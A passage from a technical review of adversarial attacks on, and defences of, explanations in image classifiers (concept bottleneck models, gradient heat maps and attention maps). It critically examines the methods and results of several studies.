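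Sinha and colleagues attribute this to spurious correlations. A jointly trained encoder can improve label prediction by letting a concept depend on anything that helps identify the class. For example, it might raise its score for "black wing" when the background is typical of a black-winged species, and an attacker could then change that score without altering the wing. This is related to concept leakage, in which concept values carry extra information about the class.

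The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it. The weight on the concept loss may also matter. For the birds it was only 0.001 in joint training, so concept errors had little effect on the encoder's training. For the knees it was 1, and which model was more vulnerable depended on the attack. Erasure worked better on the jointly trained model (62% against 54%), but the confounding attack changed that model's concept values by only 0.57 on average, compared with 1.06 for the sequentially trained one.

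### Robust Concept Learning, step by step

Sinha and colleagues argue that concepts are easy to attack because the training images leave gaps. Even a large collection of black-winged birds does not include every size, shape and pose, so training does not determine how the encoder behaves between these examples. The defence, called Robust Concept Learning, fills some of these gaps with altered images.

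For each batch of training images, it works as follows:

1. Copy each image and change the copy in small steps that increase the concept error. With step size α and correct concept labels *c*, each step is

$$\tilde{x} \leftarrow \tilde{x} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{\tilde{x}}\, L_{\text{concept}}(h(\tilde{x}), c)\big)$$

2. Calculate the label error and concept error on the original image, and the concept error on the altered copy.
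3. Add the three errors together:

$$\mathcal{L} = \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mu\,L_{\text{concept}}(h(\tilde{x}), c)$$

4. In the first half of training, set γ to 0 and update only the encoder. In the second half, update both stages with a lower learning rate.

The last step, which the researchers call the hybrid schedule, combines the early focus on concepts from sequential training with the more accurate labels from joint training.

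The method resembles the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, but the training attack targets the concepts instead of the label. The attack also doesn't have to preserve the label, so for a given size of change it is less restricted than the three test attacks. An encoder that really resisted it would therefore resist them too.

The pseudocode in the appendix contradicts the main text by defining the third error as the label error on the altered copy. A model trained that way would learn to keep the right label on altered images, but nothing would directly protect its concepts. Similar training did not make the explanations of the 2024 rationalization models significantly more robust, so the large improvement in the results below fits the main text better.

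The defence cannot be applied directly to a self-explaining network, because it compares the altered image's concepts with concept labels, which such a network lacks. Training could instead require the altered image to have the same concept values as the original, but an encoder that gave every image the same values would meet this requirement. The network might still classify well with such an encoder, because its weights also depend on the image, so the reconstruction error would be the main safeguard against this outcome. Sinha and colleagues say that their attacks can be used on any concept-based model, but they tested only bottleneck models.

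### Results and costs

The following table compares the attacks on models with and without the defence. Erasure is measured by the share of targeted concepts that the attack removed, and introduction by the number of new concepts as a percentage of the original list. Confounding is measured by the overlap between the old and new lists, which is the number of concepts they share divided by the number that appear in either. A robust model has low erasure and introduction and high overlap.

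| Attack and data | Joint | Sequential | Hybrid | Joint, defended | Hybrid, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure, digits | 67% | 44% | 51% | 22% | 18% |
| Erasure, birds | 66% | 56% | 59% | 32% | 23% |
| Erasure, knees | 62% | 54% | 54% | 5% | 1% |
| Introduction, digits | 114% | 71% | 102% | 18% | 13% |
| Introduction, birds | 33% | 30% | 31% | 13% | 23% |
| Confounding, digits (overlap) | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
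| Confounding, birds (overlap) | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Confounding, knees (average change) | 0.57 | 1.06 | 0.70 | 0.0058 | 0.0019 |

The defence helped in every row, and most of the improvement came from the altered images. Without them, the hybrid schedule was no better than sequential training in most tests. The researchers never combined the altered images with sequential training, although among the undefended models, sequential training had given the most robust concepts on the digits and in the erasure test on the birds.

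The defended models were still far from secure. If the old and new lists for a bird each contain ten concepts, an overlap of 0.20 means that about three of the original ten survive the confounding attack, and an overlap of 0.54 means that about seven do. The defence helped least against the introduction attack on birds. For the defended hybrid model, the main table reports 23% new concepts, little better than 31% without the defence, while the appendix reports 7% for the same test. The appendix pairs this 7% with a retention rate of 61%, and both numbers also appear in its results for the confounding attack, so someone may have copied them into the wrong table.

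The costs differ between data sets:

| Error without an attack | Joint | Sequential | Hybrid | Hybrid, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, label | 1% | 2% | 1% | 2% |
| Digits, concepts | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Birds, label | 19% | 24% | 21% | 28% |
| Birds, concepts | 13% | 7% | 11% | 18% |
| Knees, grade (root-mean-square error) | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Knees, concepts (root-mean-square error) | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |

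Sinha and colleagues describe the errors with and without the defence as similar. This is true for the digits, and on the knees the concepts became slightly more accurate, but not for the birds. There, the defended model's error of 18% over 112 concepts means about 20 wrong concepts for a typical photograph, compared with 8 for the sequentially trained model. The defended model's explanations change less under attack, but they contain more mistakes even without one.

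### How hard were the defended models tested?

Sinha and colleagues gave their attacks full access to the defended models' gradients and repeated the attacks with larger limits in the appendix. They did not try a different search method or adapt an attack to the defence, so their evaluation does not meet the standard Tramèr and colleagues set for adaptive attacks.

With larger limits, the erasure attack on birds became only moderately more successful against the defended model:

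| Limit on the change to each pixel | Undefended joint model | Defended hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 65% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 99% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 36% |

On the knee data, doubling the limit from 10 to 20 left the attack's success rate at 1%. This could mean that the model is very robust or that the search no longer has a useful gradient to follow, and the results don't show which.

The strength of the attacks is also unclear. For erasure, the researchers list a step size of 0.0001 and at most 1,000 steps, which can change a pixel by at most 0.1. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, as the formula for the attack requires, the search could never reach a limit of 0.2. Raising the limit to 0.4 should then have made no difference, but success against the undefended model rose from 65% to 99%. The limits for digits and knees, 30 and 10, cannot be on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual settings must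 have differed from the listed ones, or the researchers measured steps and limits on different scales.

An adapted attack might do better on the digits and birds, where the search uses concept scores that a sigmoid function has squeezed between 0 and 1. Its slope at a score *s* is *s*(1 − *s*), which is only about 0.001 at a score of 0.999. If a defended model is very confident about a concept, the term that protects the label may therefore determine the direction of almost every step. An attacker could avoid this by using the scores before the sigmoid and adjusting the balance between the two terms. It would also be easy to try starting from several random points, or first finding altered images on an undefended model.

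These omissions make the reported success rates lower limits. A determined attacker could erase at least 23% of the targeted concepts on the bird dataset, and perhaps many more. Adversarial training gives some reason for optimism, because it was one of the few defences of labels that held up when Athalye and colleagues attacked it. But Mądry and colleagues tested their network against much stronger attacks than the ones they reported for ordinary models, and similar evidence is missing here. Sinha and Zhang list the defence as effective in their 2025 survey, but both had helped to develop it.

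### When an attack on one concept spreads

The erasure test measures only whether the targeted concept disappears. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, also measured the damage to other concepts. Their model is a type of concept bottleneck model that groups concepts into attributes. For example, the attribute colour has values such as red, blue and white.

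A neural network first estimates the probability of each value of each attribute. The second stage is a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that stores how attributes and classes occur together. It gives the probability of each class *y* for every possible combination of attributes *a*, and the model takes a weighted average:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(y \mid a) \prod_{k} P(a_k \mid x)$$

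For a no-entry sign, the combination "red, circle, slash" should have a high probability and point strongly to the class "no entry".

Chen and Zhao used PGD to make the model misidentify one chosen attribute. They did not require the label to stay the same. On a set of traffic signs with four attributes, attacking any one attribute also significantly reduced the model's accuracy on the other three. Each pixel could change by at most 0.11.

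They call this attack propagation and attribute it to spurious correlations in the training data. Diamond-shaped signs in their set are always white, so a network that should recognise white can rely on the diamond shape instead. An attack on the colour then alters features that the network also uses for the shape. Another possible reason is that altered inputs often fool models other than the one they were made for, as the words inserted into reviews did, so an image made to disturb the colour predictor could also disturb a separate shape predictor.

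The researchers picked an attribute at random, altered the images to attack it, and trained the network on both the altered and the original images. Afterwards, an attack on one attribute did much less damage to the others, and the labels became more accurate under attack. As in the 2022 study, the test used the same kind of attack as the training. The damage to other attributes suggests that the erasure rates of Sinha and colleagues understate how much an explanation changes, since those rates leave out any other concepts that changed along with the target.

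Chen and Zhao also developed a second stage that, like an error-correcting code, keeps the label right when an attribute is wrong. If any two classes differ in at least three attributes, a combination with one wrong attribute is still closer to the correct class than to any other. For example, "blue, circle, slash" counts as evidence for "no entry" because no other sign is as close.

They tested it on images of five handwritten digits, where each digit is an attribute and the model has to predict the sum. With one digit under attack and a limit of 0.11, label accuracy fell below 40% with the original second stage but stayed above 80% with the new one. Both versions use the same trained network to recognise the digits, so the attack damaged the attributes equally in both, and the explanation remained as fragile as before.

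This makes a prediction-preserving attack easier in one respect, because an attacker could change the no-entry sign's colour to blue in the explanation without working to keep the label unchanged.

The correction also depends on well-separated classes. Chen and Zhao selected their data so that any two classes differed in at least three attributes. In the full traffic-sign collection, some classes differ in only one, and the method cannot correct any errors there.

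### Does a concept layer make the label more robust?

Several studies have asked whether a bottleneck protects a model without special training. According to Chen and Zhao, Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found bottleneck models more robust than ordinary networks to attacks on the label. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, add that this advantage appeared under weak to moderate attacks, especially for sequentially trained models. Rasheed and colleagues suggested that the concept layer filters out details irrelevant to the class.

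Zhang and colleagues treat the 2022 study by Sinha and colleagues as evidence for the opposite view, that a bottleneck can make a model less robust. But Sinha and colleagues did not compare bottleneck models with ordinary classifiers, and their attacks were supposed to leave the label alone. The findings conflict only if robustness of the label and robustness of the concepts are the same thing:

| Study | Target of the attack | What the researchers measured |
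|---|---|---|
| Rasheed and colleagues | The label | Label accuracy |
| Sinha and colleagues | The concepts, with the label unchanged | Changes in the concepts |
| Chen and Zhao | One or more attributes | Accuracy of the label and attributes |
| Zhang and colleagues | The label, along with random changes | Mainly changes in the label |

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, with a bottleneck model built on the same pretrained network. They used the bird photographs and RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 images in ten everyday classes with 18 labelled attributes. They trained image generators on these data and altered the generated images rather than the original photographs.

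A generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. The generator in this study also had an internal layer of concepts. The researchers could change the whole image gradually by adding noise to the latent vector, or switch individual concepts on or off before the generator produced the image. They kept only images on which both classifiers agreed and used their shared prediction as the correct label.

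The evaluation used three measures. The prediction flip rate is the percentage of changed images that receive a different label. The concept flip rate is the average number of concepts that change in the generator, so it describes the image, not the classifier's explanation. Decision function sensitivity is the distance between the bottleneck model's concept values for the original and changed images.

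On the birds, the ordinary classifier changed its label less often at every strength they tried, including these:

| Change to the image | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|
| Latent noise of size 0.05 | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Latent noise of size 0.3 | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| 1 concept switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| 10 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

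The two models were practically equal on RIVAL-10. Neither changed its label under most of the noise, and with ten concepts switched, their label-change rates were 6.22% and 6.13%.

The differences on the birds are small and the statistical evidence is weak. Zhang and colleagues evaluated both models on five random sets of 200 images. Each of the nine comparisons was significant by itself, but after they corrected for the chance of false positives across all nine, only the difference for five switched concepts remained significant (*p* = 0.032). The five sets could also share images, and the test only captures variation from the choice of images, so retraining both models might change the differences.

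A flipped label can be correct in these experiments. If the generator changes five features of a bird, the new picture may show a different species, and latent noise can have the same effect. The flip rates therefore measure how sensitive a model is to changes in the picture, including some that should change the label.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced the random changes with an automated form of PGD that looked for a wrong label on the generated bird images. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

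| Where the attacker made changes | Attack size | Ordinary classifier | Bottleneck model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent vector | 0.01 | 29.5% | 37.5% |
| Latent vector | 0.03 | 8% | 23.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.01 | 72% | 60.5% |
| Generator's concepts | 0.03 | 44% | 41% |

The bottleneck model was more robust when the attacker changed the latent vector and less robust when the attacker changed the concepts. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a bottleneck suppresses some irrelevant variation but gives attackers a new target. They present the attack as a stress test, not a direct comparison of the two models, and they don't report how much the results vary. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, which would fit a sample of 200 images. In that case, the three-point gap in the last row would be six images and could easily be due to chance.

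When the latent vector was changed, the bottleneck model switched labels more often than the ordinary classifier under random noise, but less often under a deliberate attack. When the researchers used randomized smoothing to certify robustness to changes in the latent vector, the ordinary classifier again did better on the birds. The bottleneck may protect against the worst changes, or it may only make the gradients less useful to the attacker. Testing a single type of attack is not enough to tell which.

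Zhang and colleagues recommend bottlenecks for tasks with many similar classes, based on further tests on RIVAL-10. They added ten classes that resembled the original ones and applied latent noise of size 0.5. The ordinary ResNet-50 changed its label for 9.91% of images and the bottleneck model for 7.37%. But with DenseNet-161, another standard network, the ordinary version changed its label for 9.07% and the bottleneck version for 12.24%. The bottleneck model also did slightly worse on the 200 bird species, which are similar to each other too. The choice of network thus seems to matter at least as much as the similarity of the classes.

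The study gives little evidence about whether the explanations are robust. It covers only generated images and one kind of bottleneck model, which adds concepts to a network that is already trained. Its only measure of the explanation is decision function sensitivity, which can't be computed for an ordinary classifier because it has no concept values. On the bird images, the measured distance rose from 1.87 with one switched concept to 4.46 with ten. Zhang and colleagues call the concept values comparatively stable for this reason, but stability would be a fault here because an accurate explanation has to change when ten features of a bird have changed.

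## Training ordinary networks for stable attributions

Most image classifiers have no concept layer that training could stabilize. Their heat maps are usually computed from gradients and are stable only if the gradients are, so researchers have looked for ways to train networks whose gradients change slowly with the input.

### Why curvature controls the gradient map

Let *f(x)* be the network's score for the class it predicts. The gradient map is ∇*f(x)*, with one entry per pixel. The Hessian *H(x)* is a table of second derivatives. Its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the rate at which the gradient for pixel *i* changes when pixel *j* changes. For a small change δ to the image,

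$$\nabla f(x+\delta)-\nabla f(x)\approx H(x)\,\delta, \qquad \|H(x)\,\delta\|_2\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Each eigenvalue of *H* is the factor by which *H* scales a step in one direction, and λ_max is the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value. An attacker who steps in the direction for λ_max changes the map by the full amount this limit allows.

A function of two features shows the effect:

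$$f(x_1,x_2)=2x_1+2x_2+10\,(x_1-x_2)^2$$

| Input | Output | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 4.0 | (2, 2) |
| (1.05, 0.95) | 4.1 | (4, 0) |
| (0.95, 1.05) | 4.1 | (0, 4) |
| (1.05, 1.05) | 4.2 | (2, 2) |

The second and third inputs have the same output, but only the first feature matters in one map and only the second in the other. The Hessian's eigenvalues are 40 in the direction (1, −1) and 0 in the direction (1, 1). The step from (1, 1) to (1.05, 0.95) is about 0.071 long, and multiplying this by 40 gives 2.83, the length of the map's change from (2, 2) to (4, 0). The step from (1, 1) to (1.05, 1.05) raises the output twice as much but doesn't change the map.

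If the factor 10 in the formula were 1, the largest eigenvalue would be 4, and the map at (1.05, 0.95) would be (2.2, 1.8). Training for low curvature aims to reduce the largest eigenvalue in this way. In a deep network the Hessian varies from point to point, so a limit on how much the map changes over a larger step has to use the largest eigenvalue anywhere between the two images.

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave a geometric account of the same effect. They looked at the surface formed by all inputs with the same output. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. An attacker who keeps the output constant has to move along the surface, so the gradient can turn only where the surface bends. For networks with smooth units, they proved that

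$$\|n(x)-n(x_0)\|\le|\kappa_{\max}|\;d(x,x_0)$$

Here *n(x)* is the gradient divided by its length, κ_max is the surface's largest curvature in the neighbourhood, and *d* is the length of the shortest path along the surface between the two images. On a strongly curved surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images can have very different maps.

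Because *n* does not depend on the gradient's length, the Hessian alone does not determine how fast the map turns. Multiplying *f* by 0.1 reduces every entry of the Hessian to a tenth but leaves the surfaces and the gradient's direction unchanged. Software usually normalises heat maps before displaying them, so a training method that merely shrinks all gradients can lower the eigenvalues without making the displayed maps any steadier.

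Dombrowski and colleagues also showed that an attacker can choose the new map freely. Their search minimises

$$\|E(x^*)-E_{\text{target}}\|^2+\gamma\,\|f(x^*)-f(x)\|^2$$

where *E*_target is the map the attacker wants and γ sets the importance of keeping the output unchanged. They attacked 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods, using a standard network called VGG-16. A photograph of a dog received the heat map of a cat, and another image received one that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". Every label stayed the same, and the median change in the network's output was on the order of 0.001.

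### Attacking a network made of straight pieces

This search follows the slope of the first term, which depends on the Hessian. In a ReLU network the Hessian is zero inside every linear piece, so the slope gives the search no direction to follow. Ghorbani and colleagues had avoided the same problem by using a smooth approximation.

The two-input network from the discussion of the stability condition, 4 ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂), has the map (4, −3) at (1.01, 1). Lowering *x*₁ by 0.02 changes the map to (0, 1), but a gradient search started at (1.01, 1) never finds this change.

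Dombrowski and colleagues therefore ran their search on a copy of the network in which softplus replaces ReLU:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(u)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta u}\big)$$

The parameter β controls how closely this smooth curve follows ReLU's sharp corner. With β = 100, the first entry of the map at (1.01, 1) is 2.92 instead of 4, and lowering *x*₁ reduces it at a rate of about 79, which gives the search a direction to follow. After the search finishes, the tester runs the altered image through the original ReLU network to check that the attack still works. At β = 10,000, the curve is so close to ReLU that this rate is practically zero again, so a careful tester tries several values of β.

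Softplus can also serve as a defence. In the theorem, κ_max is at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights, so a smaller β puts a tighter limit on the surface's curvature. Dombrowski and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and used softplus, with β around 1, only to compute the explanation. This recovered the original map on manipulated images. Even when they attacked the smoothed explanation directly, it was much harder to manipulate than the unsmoothed one. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, gave similar protection but needed 10 to 50 times as many passes through the network.

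The smoothed map describes a network that can differ greatly from the one making the prediction. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour replaced the ReLU units in a trained ResNet-50 with softplus at β = 1 and used the modified network for predictions as well. Accuracy on ten classes fell from 77% to 10%, no better than guessing.

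### Robust Attribution Regularization

Instead of smoothing the explanation afterwards, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Attribution Regularization*, changed how the network learns. They built on integrated gradients, but replaced the usual path from a baseline image with a path *r(t)* from a training image *x* to an altered copy *x′*, and the class score with the classification loss ℓ:

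$$\text{IG}_i(x,x')=\int_0^1\frac{\partial \ell(r(t))}{\partial x_i}\,r_i'(t)\,dt$$

Entry *i* is the part of the change in the loss that comes from pixel *i*. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y)+\lambda\max_{x'}\,s\big(\text{IG}(x,x')\big)\Big]$$

where *x′* ranges over all images within a set distance of *x*, and *s* measures the size of the list of attributions.

The choice of *s* decides how much this protects. Integrated gradients are complete, meaning that the entries add up to the total change, ℓ(*x′*) − ℓ(*x*). If *s* simply adds up the entries and λ = 1, the expression in brackets becomes

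$$\ell(x)+\max_{x'}\big[\ell(x')-\ell(x)\big]=\max_{x'}\ell(x')$$

The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues already encourages stable attributions, but only weakly, because positive and negative changes can cancel. If an alteration adds 3 to the loss through one pixel and subtracts 3 through another, the sum is zero even though both attributions changed a lot. The stability penalty of self-explaining networks has the same weakness. Chen and colleagues prevented this cancellation by summing absolute values, which gives 6 in the example. They also trained a version that combines the signed and absolute sums.

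The penalty limits changes in the explanation because integrals over consecutive parts of a path add up. If the path runs from the baseline to *x* and then to *x′*, the attributions at *x′* differ from those at *x* by exactly IG(*x*, *x′*). The penalty also grows with the steepness of the loss. For example, a linear classifier has the same gradient map for every image, but its penalty still rises with the size of its weights. The method therefore flattens the loss as well as straightening it, which helps explain why it also makes predicted labels harder to change.

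For networks with a single layer, Chen and colleagues proved that training is the same whether it uses the plain sum of the features' contributions or the sum of their absolute values. The worst alteration pushes every feature in the harmful direction, so no contributions cancel. With weights of 2 and −1 and a limit of 0.1 per feature, the two features lower the score by 0.2 and 0.1, and both sums give a drop of 0.3. Robust labels and robust attributions are therefore the same goal in single-layer networks but not in deeper ones.

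Chen and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits, images of clothing, traffic signs and flowers. It made attributions much more robust than normal training did, and consistently more robust than adversarial training. The predicted labels were about as robust to attacks as they were after adversarial training. But when training stopped, the attribution term was still much larger than the classification loss. Chen and colleagues suspect that current optimisation methods do not minimise their objective well.

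*FAR* (2020) gives a general training formula that includes adversarial training and the objective of Chen and colleagues as special cases. *Enhanced Regularizers for Attributional Robustness* (2020) proposes a different penalty, also relates it to adversarial training, and describes robust attribution as an extension of robust prediction.

In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) trained ordinary networks with a penalty inspired by the Lipschitz condition, then used adversarial attacks on these networks as explanations instead of heat maps. To explain why a network did not classify a picture as "tabby cat", they used an attack to raise the score for that class and looked at what changed in the picture, in this case the contrast of the stripes and whiskers. This works only if the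 network is robust enough that an attack has to produce visible features. On CIFAR-10, their network scored 68.4% on clean images, while an adversarially trained one scored 90.9%. Their network was more accurate only under attacks that changed the pixels by more than about 3 brightness steps out of 255 (root mean square).

### How to compare two heat maps

Most of these studies score stability by comparing the map before an attack with the map after it. Top-*k* overlap is the share of the *k* highest-scoring pixels that stay among the top *k*. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of all pixel pairs that have the same order in both maps minus the share that have opposite orders, so it runs from −1 to 1.

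Chen and colleagues illustrate both measures with a photograph of a windflower, which they attacked with the method of Ghorbani and colleagues. All three networks still gave the correct label:

| Training | Overlap of the top 1,000 pixels | Kendall's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.1% | 0.26 |
| Penalty on absolute values | 58.8% | 0.67 |
| Penalty combining both sums | 60.1% | 0.70 |

At a correlation of 0.26, 63% of all pixel pairs kept their order, although the top of the ranking had changed almost completely. Most pixels in a photograph have low scores, and they contribute most of the pairs. Rank correlation therefore mainly reflects the background rather than the few pixels that a user looks at.

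Top-*k* overlap has the opposite problem, because it ignores how far a highlighted pixel has moved. If the map marks the edge of a petal with a line one pixel wide and the whole line shifts by one pixel, the overlap falls to zero, even though a person would see the same explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise lowered the overlap but kept the overall shape of the maps. Kamath and colleagues criticised these measures at the AAAI conference in 2024. A low overlap can make harmless noise look like a successful attack, and some of the instability that researchers want to remove through training may come from the measure.

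Dombrowski and colleagues compared the maps as images, using measures such as the structural similarity index, which is based on patterns instead of individual ranks. Mehrpanah and colleagues treated each map as one long vector and measured the angle between the old and new vectors. They warn that no robustness score is meaningful alone. In their study, the ResNet-50 that fell to 10% accuracy had the most stable explanations.

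### Lower curvature through a larger learning rate

Adding a curvature penalty to the training loss directly discourages the gradient from changing quickly as the input changes. Mehrpanah and colleagues name Wang and colleagues (2020) among those who did this. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature, has over 22 billion entries for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, so nobody computes it in full. Estimating it takes less computation but still requires second derivatives at every training step.

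Mehrpanah and colleagues propose using a side effect of ordinary training instead. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, repeatedly changes the network's parameters by a small step against the gradient of the loss. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Near the bottom of a valley with curvature *c*, a parameter at distance *w* from the lowest point moves to

$$w\leftarrow(1-\eta c)\,w$$

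If η*c* is greater than 2, each step overshoots by more than the last and the parameter leaves the valley. Training can therefore settle in valleys with a curvature of up to 400 when η = 0.005, but only up to 4 when η = 0.5. A large learning rate rules out sharp valleys without a penalty term in the loss.

This limits curvature with respect to the parameters, whereas the heat map depends on curvature with respect to the pixels. The two curvatures are related because the first layer multiplies pixels by parameters, so a small change to either has a similar effect on later layers. Mehrpanah and colleagues combine earlier results of this kind to bound curvature with respect to the pixels by a constant times curvature with respect to the parameters, which is at most 2/η.

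The chain shows that a larger learning rate lowers an upper bound on the curvature, but the curvature need not fall with it. A curvature of 3 satisfies a bound of 400 and also a bound of 4. To conclude that the curvature falls, Mehrpanah and colleagues need further assumptions about the gaps between the bounds and the quantities they limit. Their proposition also assumes a constant learning rate and a network close to the end of training, while in the experiments the rate decayed and training stopped at a chosen loss. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the proposition.

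They trained a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 on Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet with ten classes. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and lets each patch draw information from the others. The comparison included these alternatives:

- an explicit penalty on the squared length of the gradient
- adversarial training with a single attack step
- sharpness-aware minimization, which looks for parameters whose neighbours also have a low loss
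- smoother units in place of ReLU, used from the start of training

Sensitivity in the table is the distance between the normalised maps before and after an attack, averaged over 500 images. The distance is 0 if the map's direction stays the same and 2 if the direction reverses.

| Training | Accuracy, ResNet-50 | Accuracy, ViT-B/16 | Sensitivity, ResNet-50 | Sensitivity, ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
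| Small learning rate | 77% | 67% | 0.61 | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 73% | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty | 84% | 74% | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 68% | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 79% | 66% | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Smoother units | 75% | 63% | 0.10 | 0.07 |

For the ResNet-50, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to an angle of 35 degrees, and 0.10 to 6 degrees. The large learning rate matched the explicit penalty on both networks, and training with the explicit penalty took about four times as long. Adversarial training and sharpness-aware minimization also took longer, because they need an extra pass through the network at each step.

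The baseline makes the gain look larger than it would in normal practice. The baseline ResNet-50 used a learning rate of 0.005, a hundredth of the large one, and was six percentage points less accurate. Someone tuning for accuracy alone would already have chosen a larger rate. The vision transformer could train with a large learning rate only when the rate was 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for its final layer.

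The alternatives were also weaker than their names suggest. Mehrpanah and colleagues' "explicit curvature regularization" penalises the slope, not the Hessian, and they did not test Robust Attribution Regularization. Adversarial training allowed a change of only 0.0001 on the ResNet-50. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of about 60 brightness steps, this is 0.006 of a step. The altered image is then almost identical to the original, so adding its loss to the ordinary loss, as the method does, nearly doubles every gradient. This has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, which could explain part of the method's improvement.

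The order changes on other data. For a smaller ResNet on CIFAR-10, sensitivity was 0.35 with the small learning rate, 0.24 with the large one and 0.18 with adversarial training. The explicit penalty raised it to 0.57.

### A weak attack

The attack in these experiments was small. Mehrpanah and colleagues standardised the pixel values and limited the total change to an ℓ2 distance of 1. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so spreading this change evenly moves each value by 0.0026 standard deviations, or about 0.15 brightness levels. Ghorbani and colleagues allowed changes of up to 8 levels. For gradient maps, the search took ten steps of size 0.01. If 0.01 is the length of each step, the search covered at most a tenth of the allowed distance.

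They also did without a smooth substitute for ReLU. They computed the gradient of the logarithm of the class probability instead of the raw score, and point out that its second derivatives are not zero even in a ReLU network. This is true, but it restores only part of the missing signal. Write *z_k* for the score of class *k* and *p_k* for its probability. For the predicted class *i*,

$$\nabla\log p_i=\sum_{k\ne i}p_k\,(\nabla z_i-\nabla z_k)$$

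Inside a linear piece, the gradients of the scores are constant and only the probabilities vary, so the search can change the map's direction by shifting probability among the nine other classes. It still gets no signal about the ReLU borders, where the gradients of the scores jump. With only two classes, the sum would have a single term whose direction is fixed inside each piece, so the search would get no signal at all.

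A second experiment by Mehrpanah and colleagues suggests that the search did miss changes. They applied random changes to the images and measured the same sensitivity. For the ResNet-50 and the plain gradient map, the results were:

| Training | Attack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| Small learning rate | 0.61 | 0.23 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Adversarial training | 0.21 | 0.19 |
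| Explicit penalty | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Large learning rate | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Smoother units | 0.10 | 0.15 |

A search for the worst change should do at least as much damage as random changes of the same size. Here it did less damage than random changes on exactly the three kinds of network that looked most robust. Unless the random changes were larger than the attack allowed, the search must have failed on these networks, and the figures of 0.10 and 0.11 are far too low. Athalye and colleagues documented the same kind of failure in attacks on defended image classifiers.

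The random changes disturbed the map about a third less after training with the large learning rate than with the small one, and on the vision transformer sensitivity fell from 0.05 to 0.01. A larger learning rate thus seems to protect explanations against accidental noise. Testing whether it also protects them against an attacker would require a smooth substitute network, many more steps and several random starting points.

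### Why attention maps do not benefit

Vision transformers provide another kind of heat map. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches, and its attention layers give each patch a weight that sets how much information they take from it. The softmax function makes the weights positive and scales them to add up to 1. Many people read these weights directly as an explanation.

The methods that steadied gradient maps often made attention maps less stable. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured this on the same data with five ways of reading attention. Rollout and flow are two methods that trace attention through all the layers:

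| Attention map | Small learning rate | Large learning rate | Explicit penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| Average of all layers | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Rollout | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Flow | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Attention combined with gradients | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

They explain the result by entropy, a measure of how evenly the attention weights are spread. An attacker cannot move much of the attention if a layer has to spread it almost evenly, but may shift nearly all of it from one patch to another if the layer can concentrate it on a few patches. A large learning rate allows this concentration and so lets an attacker shift more of the attention.

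The numbers fit this account, but the stable maps were nearly uniform. With the small learning rate, the average entropy was 5.26 out of a maximum of 5.27, equivalent to equal attention on about 192 of the 196 patches. These maps were stable because they highlighted almost nothing. With the large learning rate, the entropy was 5.03, equivalent to about 153 patches, and the maps were less stable and somewhat more informative.

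To test their account, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that does not make the weights add up to 1. The large learning rate then reduced the sensitivity of the final layer's map from 0.47 to 0.33 and that of rollout from 0.29 to 0.17, but raised that of attention combined with gradients from 0.73 to 1.01. The improvement appeared with only one of the functions they tried, and the final layer's sensitivity was still more than twice the value for softmax. The experiment supports their account of why softmax attention behaves differently, but it does not provide a more stable explanation.

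### Maps that should move with the image

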